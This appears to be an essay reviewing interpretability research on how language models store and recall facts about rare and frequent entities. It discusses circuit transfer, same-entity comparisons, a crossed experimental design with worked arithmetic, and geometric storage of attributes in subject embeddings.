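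A circuit's performance depended mainly on which people it was tested on. The circuit found on the lowest-frequency band did about as well on the highest-frequency band as the circuit found on that band. The high-frequency circuit did poorly on rare people, but the low-frequency circuit had no clear advantage on them. The researchers tested GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. They plot the results without listing the values, so the size of any remaining difference is uncertain.

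They suggest that models recall rare facts poorly because they represent those facts weakly, and that the circuits are equally capable. Weaker representations would also be consistent with the smaller norms Cheang and colleagues found for less popular people.

The transfer result is the best evidence so far that the model uses the same recall machinery across levels of exposure, but the method could miss important differences. The circuit for GPT-2 Small contains about a quarter of the model's connections, enough to include several routes to an answer. A circuit found on rare people could therefore contain one route that works for them and another that works for frequent people. Separate routes are less likely in GPT-2 Medium, where the circuit contains about 9% of the connections.

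The method also treats each MLP as a single component. If rare and frequent facts used different neurons within the same MLP, their circuits would still look identical. Whether that difference in neurons counts as different machinery or different content depends on how finely one divides the model.

The weak representations may also result from the model seeing each fact worded only one way, instead of from low frequency. Each person in the lowest band had only one biography, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on a single biography per person could recite it but rarely answer questions about it. The frequent people in the corpus may reduce this problem, as the celebrities did in their experiment. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could give rare and frequent people the same number of different biographies and vary only how often each one appears.

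*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found a similar pattern in a task that involves copying earlier text. The circuits for different frequency bands varied, but they shared a core that contained a disproportionate number of the attention heads known to perform copying. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this core included all 25 heads with the characteristic copying pattern. Copying does not require a stored fact, so this result is stronger evidence for shared circuits in general than for shared circuits in factual recall.

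Comparing how well circuits perform is also safer than counting the components they share. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), many attention heads had tied scores. Breaking those ties at random reduced the measured overlap between circuits to about 0.03 (1 would mean identical sets), although the scores had not changed. Two frequency bands could therefore appear to use different circuits because of how the researcher breaks ties.

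### Comparing known and unknown facts at the same frequency

Neither Zucchet's study nor Ou's compares facts the model knows with facts it doesn't within one frequency band. Zucchet and colleagues mostly report averages over whole populations, and Ou and colleagues selected 300 examples for each frequency band and entity type without separating known from unknown facts. The low-frequency examples probably include more unknown facts, so a difference between bands could reflect failed recall as well as low exposure. The bands are also broad, and the highest includes people with six biographies and people with 27.

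The 120,000 rare people in the fine-tuning experiment would be a good place to start a closer comparison. The model knew about half of their attributes before fine-tuning, and random sampling should have given roughly 14,000 of them exactly 11 biographies each. Researchers could compare known and unknown values of the same attribute among these 14,000 people, but would also need to match the facts on how recently each person had appeared.

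If the circuit is intact and the memory is weak, attention from the answer position to the name should be similar for known and unknown facts, but a probe on the subject representation should identify the correct value much less often for unknown facts. If the probe identifies the correct value equally well in both cases and the model fails to move it to the answer position, the problem is extraction.

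A further test could show whether the model uses separate machinery to recall rare facts. Researchers could choose known facts about people with 11 biographies and people with 89, the approximate average for the frequent group, and match them on the model's confidence in the answer. They could then switch off the components that matter most for recalling the frequent facts, and compare the effect with that of switching off the same number of randomly chosen components. If the model still recalls the rare facts much better than the frequent ones, it must have another way to recall them. If recall falls equally for both groups, and does so again when the researchers switch off the components that matter most for the rare facts, the machinery is probably shared.

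## What comparisons within one entity can show

A researcher can hold exposure to an entity constant, without counting its mentions in the training data, by comparing two questions about it, one that the model answers correctly and one that it doesn't. For example, a model might correctly name Edda Varnholt's instrument but not her birthplace. Both questions contain the same name, so a difference in activations between them can't come from the name's tokenization, its frequency in training, or a familiarity signal that depends only on the name.

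Comparing two questions about the same entity restricts where the researcher can measure. If the relation comes after the name, the activations at the name are the same for both questions, so comparing them shows no difference. The researcher has to measure at the answer position or put the relation before the name. Either way, the prompts differ in wording before the point of measurement, and that wording also affects the activations.

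Brzezinka's study of the Polish Bielik models shows how much a question's wording can affect familiarity probes. Probes trained on one type of entity usually worked well on the others. The only large drops involved cities, for which the question began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When he worded questions about cities and writers the same way, probes transferred to cities with an AUROC of at least 0.999 in every model.

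### What the two relations do not share

Some relations are easier than others for the same entities. When Wang and Song tested commercial models on public figures the models recognised, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the right age for 97.1%, the right occupation for 92.6% and the right country of residence for 87.2%. Every model gave the right gender over 99.9% of the time, but a model can often guess gender from the first name.

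The gap in recall between relations can be much larger. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) tested a Qwen model on questions about 19 companies. The model scored 0.72 on average for stock-market symbols and industries, but 0.42 for past revenues. In same-entity pairs drawn from data like these, the known fact will usually be an industry and the unknown one a revenue figure, so a probe could still succeed just by detecting the relation.

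Choosing only relations with hard-to-guess answers helps, but it leaves few pairs that apply to the same entity. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) started from 24 relations in a standard question set and kept the four that were clearly defined and had hard-to-guess answers. These were a product's maker, a work's author, a musician's label and a person's spouse. Only the last two naturally apply to the same entity, such as a married singer.

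Models' answers also vary by relation when the subject is invented. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about invented concepts. The models often acknowledged that a concept did not exist when asked directly, yet answered questions about its other attributes as if it did. They also made up etymologies and applications more readily than dates and places. Lu and colleagues found that relation had a similar effect, but they used different invented subjects for each relation. Asking about several attributes of the same concept rules out the choice of subject as the explanation.

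### Each fact's own exposure

The two relations usually differ in fact exposure as well, as Varnholt's instrument and birthplace do, and fame may widen the difference.

The gap between recall of names and recall of dates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is observational evidence for this. The table shows how often models recalled names and founding or opening years, grouped by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the entity.

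| Wikipedia editions | Number of items | Names recalled | Years recalled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 29.9% | 25.9% | 4.0 points |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61.4% | 53.3% | 8.1 points |
| 16 or more | 39 | 72.8% | 47.3% | 25.5 points |

According to the paper, a model learns a fact only if that fact itself appears often enough. Suppose one bridge has 5,000 mentions and another has 200, but each has 20 sentences that give its opening year. A model would have no more chance of learning the first bridge's opening year than the second's, even though it sees the first bridge mentioned 25 times as often.

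The table is weaker evidence than a same-entity comparison, because the names and the years seem to come from separate sets of questions about different entities. The most prominent group is also small, and its mix of entities could affect the gap. Models recalled the founding years of towns and other places 31 percentage points less often than expected from their prominence, and those of journals 20 points more often. If the most prominent group has a larger share of questions about places, that accounts for part of the wider gap.

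These averages also can't show that a single model has a sharp threshold, because they combine many models of different sizes. If there is a threshold, it may apply to recall rather than storage, since popularity affected recall much more than encoding in the tests by Calderon and colleagues.

Uneven knowledge also makes it harder to say which entities a model knows. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, point out that a model may recognise someone through one fact and still fail a question about another. They therefore asked 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 entities and accepted any specific, correct fact that the question had not supplied. Researchers who use one or two fixed questions to label entities will class some recognised entities as unknown.

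Their results also include names that appear with little other information. On average, only 9% of the models recognised a person from the author list of GPT-5's system card, the document OpenAI published about GPT-5. Li and Shi think this is because such names appear only inside a long list of contributors. They did not search the models' training data, so they can't rule out that some models never trained on the list.

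### Crossing the relations

An experimenter who uses invented people can also cancel out the difference between relations. The text states only relation 1, such as the instrument they play, for group A and only relation 2, such as their birthplace, for group B, with the same number of statements about each person. The experimenter then asks the model about both relations for everyone.

In the crossed version, the model is trained equally often on both relations and both sets of answers. Withholding the birthplace from everyone would be simpler, but the model would then have no training on birthplaces, and that lack of training could explain any difference.

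Let S(A,1) be the average of some internal measure, such as a norm or a probe's score, when the question asks about relation 1 for people in group A. Suppose each average is the sum of a baseline m, a group effect g, a relation effect r and, if the text stated the fact, an effect of knowledge K:

S(A,1) = m + g_A + r₁ + K

S(A,2) = m + g_A + r₂

S(B,1) = m + g_B + r₁

S(B,2) = m + g_B + r₂ + K.

Subtracting within each group removes the baseline and the group effect. Group A gives S(A,1) − S(A,2) = r₁ − r₂ + K, and group B gives S(B,2) − S(B,1) = r₂ − r₁ + K. Adding the two removes the relation effects and leaves 2K, so

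K = ½ {[S(A,1) − S(A,2)] + [S(B,2) − S(B,1)]}.

The following values are invented.

| | Relation 1 | Relation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6.5 (taught) | 5.0 |
| Group B | 4.0 | 3.5 (taught) |

The effect of knowledge is ½ [(6.5 − 5.0) + (3.5 − 4.0)] = ½ (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.5. An experimenter with only group A would have reported 1.5, three times the actual effect, because relation 1 scores 1.0 higher than relation 2 regardless of knowledge. With only group B, the experimenter would have concluded that knowledge lowers the measure.

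### When the effects do not add

The formula assumes that entity and relation effects add, which may not be true. Suppose knowledge has no effect, but every value in group A is twice the corresponding value in group B, perhaps because group A's names produce larger activations. If group B scores 3 and 2 on the two relations, group A scores 6 and 4. The formula gives ½ [(6 − 4) + (2 − 3)] = 0.5, although the true effect is zero. Taking logarithms first would solve the problem here because it turns multiplication into addition. But the equations can fit the four averages exactly with or without logarithms, so the averages cannot show which scale is right.

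Random assignment makes the additivity assumption much less important. The same formula is also the average of S(A,1) − S(B,1) and S(B,2) − S(A,2), which compare people who were taught a relation with people who were not. If the groups are large and random, each difference estimates the effect of teaching one relation, without assuming additivity. In the worked example, the differences are 2.5 and −1.5. Values so far apart mean either that teaching has opposite effects on the two relations or that the groups differ in some other way. In the second case, the estimate of 0.5 depends entirely on additivity.

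K also measures the effect of teaching a fact, which is not quite the same as the effect of knowing it. If the model learns only 80% of the taught facts, and teaching the other 20% has no effect on the measure, the effect per learned fact is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The second condition is doubtful because teaching a fact may affect the measure even if the model cannot recall it.

Fact exposure also differs, since the text never states the missing relation. The model has read Varnholt's name next to "plays the" but never next to "was born in", so the familiar combination of words could affect the activations. Adding equally frequent sham statements of the missing relation would address this.

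No published study appears to have used the crossed design, or to have withheld some attributes of invented people and then probed or patched the model to compare the taught attributes with the missing ones. Zucchet and colleagues left out whole people instead of single attributes. Ou and colleagues taught new facts about existing celebrities, but grouped their results by frequency and entity type.

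No one seems to have tested known-entity features on two relations of one entity either, since Ferrando and colleagues and Brzezinka both compared different entities. The probe in *Toward a Gricean Retreat* might suit such a test. It predicts whether the model's answer will be specific, such as a named city, or only a general category, which could differ between relations. But a specific answer can still be wrong, so the probe would not measure knowledge directly.

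### Equal exposure to every fact about a subject

Even if a model sees every fact about an entity equally often, it may recall only some of them. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied this in a small artificial setting with 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Each relation randomly pairs every subject with a different answer from the same set of 4,096. The model is a one-layer transformer that reads one token for the subject and one for the relation.

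Every fact has the same token count and wording. With 16 relations there are 65,536 facts. Training ran for up to 15,000 steps of 1,024 examples each, so each fact appeared up to about 234 times if the examples were drawn evenly.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model can store all the facts about a subject in the vector for its token, called the embedding. The vector combines one part for each attribute, and the MLP selects the part that the relation asks for. A simplified version with two relations shows how this works. Let a₁ represent a person's birthplace and a₂ the city where they work. The subject's vector is

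s = P₁a₁ + P₂a₂,

where the matrices P₁ and P₂ place the two cities in different parts of the space without changing their lengths. To read out the birthplace, the model multiplies by the transpose of P₁:

P₁ᵀs = a₁ + P₁ᵀP₂a₂.

If the two parts don't overlap, P₁ᵀP₂ is zero and the result is exactly the birthplace. If the vector is too short to keep the parts separate, they overlap, and the result also contains a trace of the workplace. Suppose the birthplace scores 1 and the trace gives the workplace 0.6. If chance similarities between the cities' vectors add 0.5 to the workplace's score, it rises to 1.1 and the workplace ranks above the birthplace.

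The proof requires a vector whose length grows with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. In the experiments, 128 numbers per vector were enough to store all 16 relations perfectly. When the researchers froze the subject vectors at their random starting values, so that the rest of the model had to store the facts, each vector needed 512 numbers.

Several tests support this account of the trained models. For each relation, a linear map recovered nearly every attribute from the vectors of subjects not used to fit it. When the researchers changed a subject's vector to encode a different answer for one relation, the model's answer for that relation changed, while its answers for other relations mostly stayed the same. The researchers also made up new facts and computed subject vectors to encode them. With these vectors, the model answered many questions about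 the new facts without further training.

They found similar linear structure in pretrained language models. For each relation in T-REx, a benchmark that matches Wikipedia text to Wikidata facts, they fitted a map from the activation at the name's last token to the answer's first token. In three models, the maps ranked the right token first for 53% to 55% of the test facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. This evidence is correlational, and the test included only facts the models knew.

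Such maps could overcome the main limitation of same-entity comparisons. The activation at Varnholt's name is the same for both questions, but one map can decode her instrument from it and another can decode her birthplace. Applying the maps to unknown facts could help show whether recall fails at the name or during extraction.

### Right subject, wrong attribute

When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too short to hold 16 relations, the geometry predicted two kinds of error. The model might return another attribute of the right subject, or it might confuse neighbours in the space, giving the answer for a similar subject or an answer whose vector lies close to the right one. With vectors of 24, 32 or 48 numbers, 84% to 89% of the errors were of these two kinds, and most were other attributes of the right subject.

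In the table, the last column adds the correct answers to the errors that named another attribute of the subject.

| Subject vectors | Length | Correct answers | Errors naming another attribute of the subject | All answers naming some attribute of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 3% | 41% | 43% |
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 79% |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 93% |
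| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 73% |

A random wrong answer would name another attribute of the subject only 0.37% of the time. With learned vectors of length 24, the model named an attribute of the right subject for 79% of the questions, but only about one in 13 of those answers was the attribute asked for. That is little better than choosing at random among the subject's 16 attributes. With vectors of length 48, almost two-thirds of such answers were correct. The smaller model had linked most subjects to their attributes but could hardly select the right one.

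A model could make the same errors without storing attributes in separate parts of a vector if it learned which 16 answers go with each subject and made little use of the relation. The frozen models weaken this explanation because they returned another attribute of the subject much less often at nearly the same accuracy. The pattern therefore depends on learned vectors. But the frozen models also had longer vectors, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of learning.

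Equal exposure cannot remove this difference between known and unknown facts. Even when two facts about one subject appear equally often, the model can confuse one of them with a third because their parts of the vector overlap. According to the view that competing associations cause errors, a model usually gives a wrong answer because that answer appeared more often than the right one or resembles something that did, but overlap can cause an error without either condition.

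At length 48, the model gave 36% of its probability to the correct attribute and 34% to the subject's 15 other attributes combined. Even when it answered wrongly, it typically ranked the correct attribute third out of 4,096. Inside the model, a known fact may therefore differ from an unknown one by a small change in the balance between attributes, with the unknown fact still strongly represented.

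This result may apply only to some relations in real language models. In the experiment, any answer could belong to any relation, whereas a real model asked for a birthplace is unlikely to answer "cellist". Such errors are more plausible between relations with the same type of answer, such as the cities where someone was born and works, or the names of someone's father and husband. Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance between the errors in their experiment and the factual errors of large models, but have not tested whether they have the same cause.
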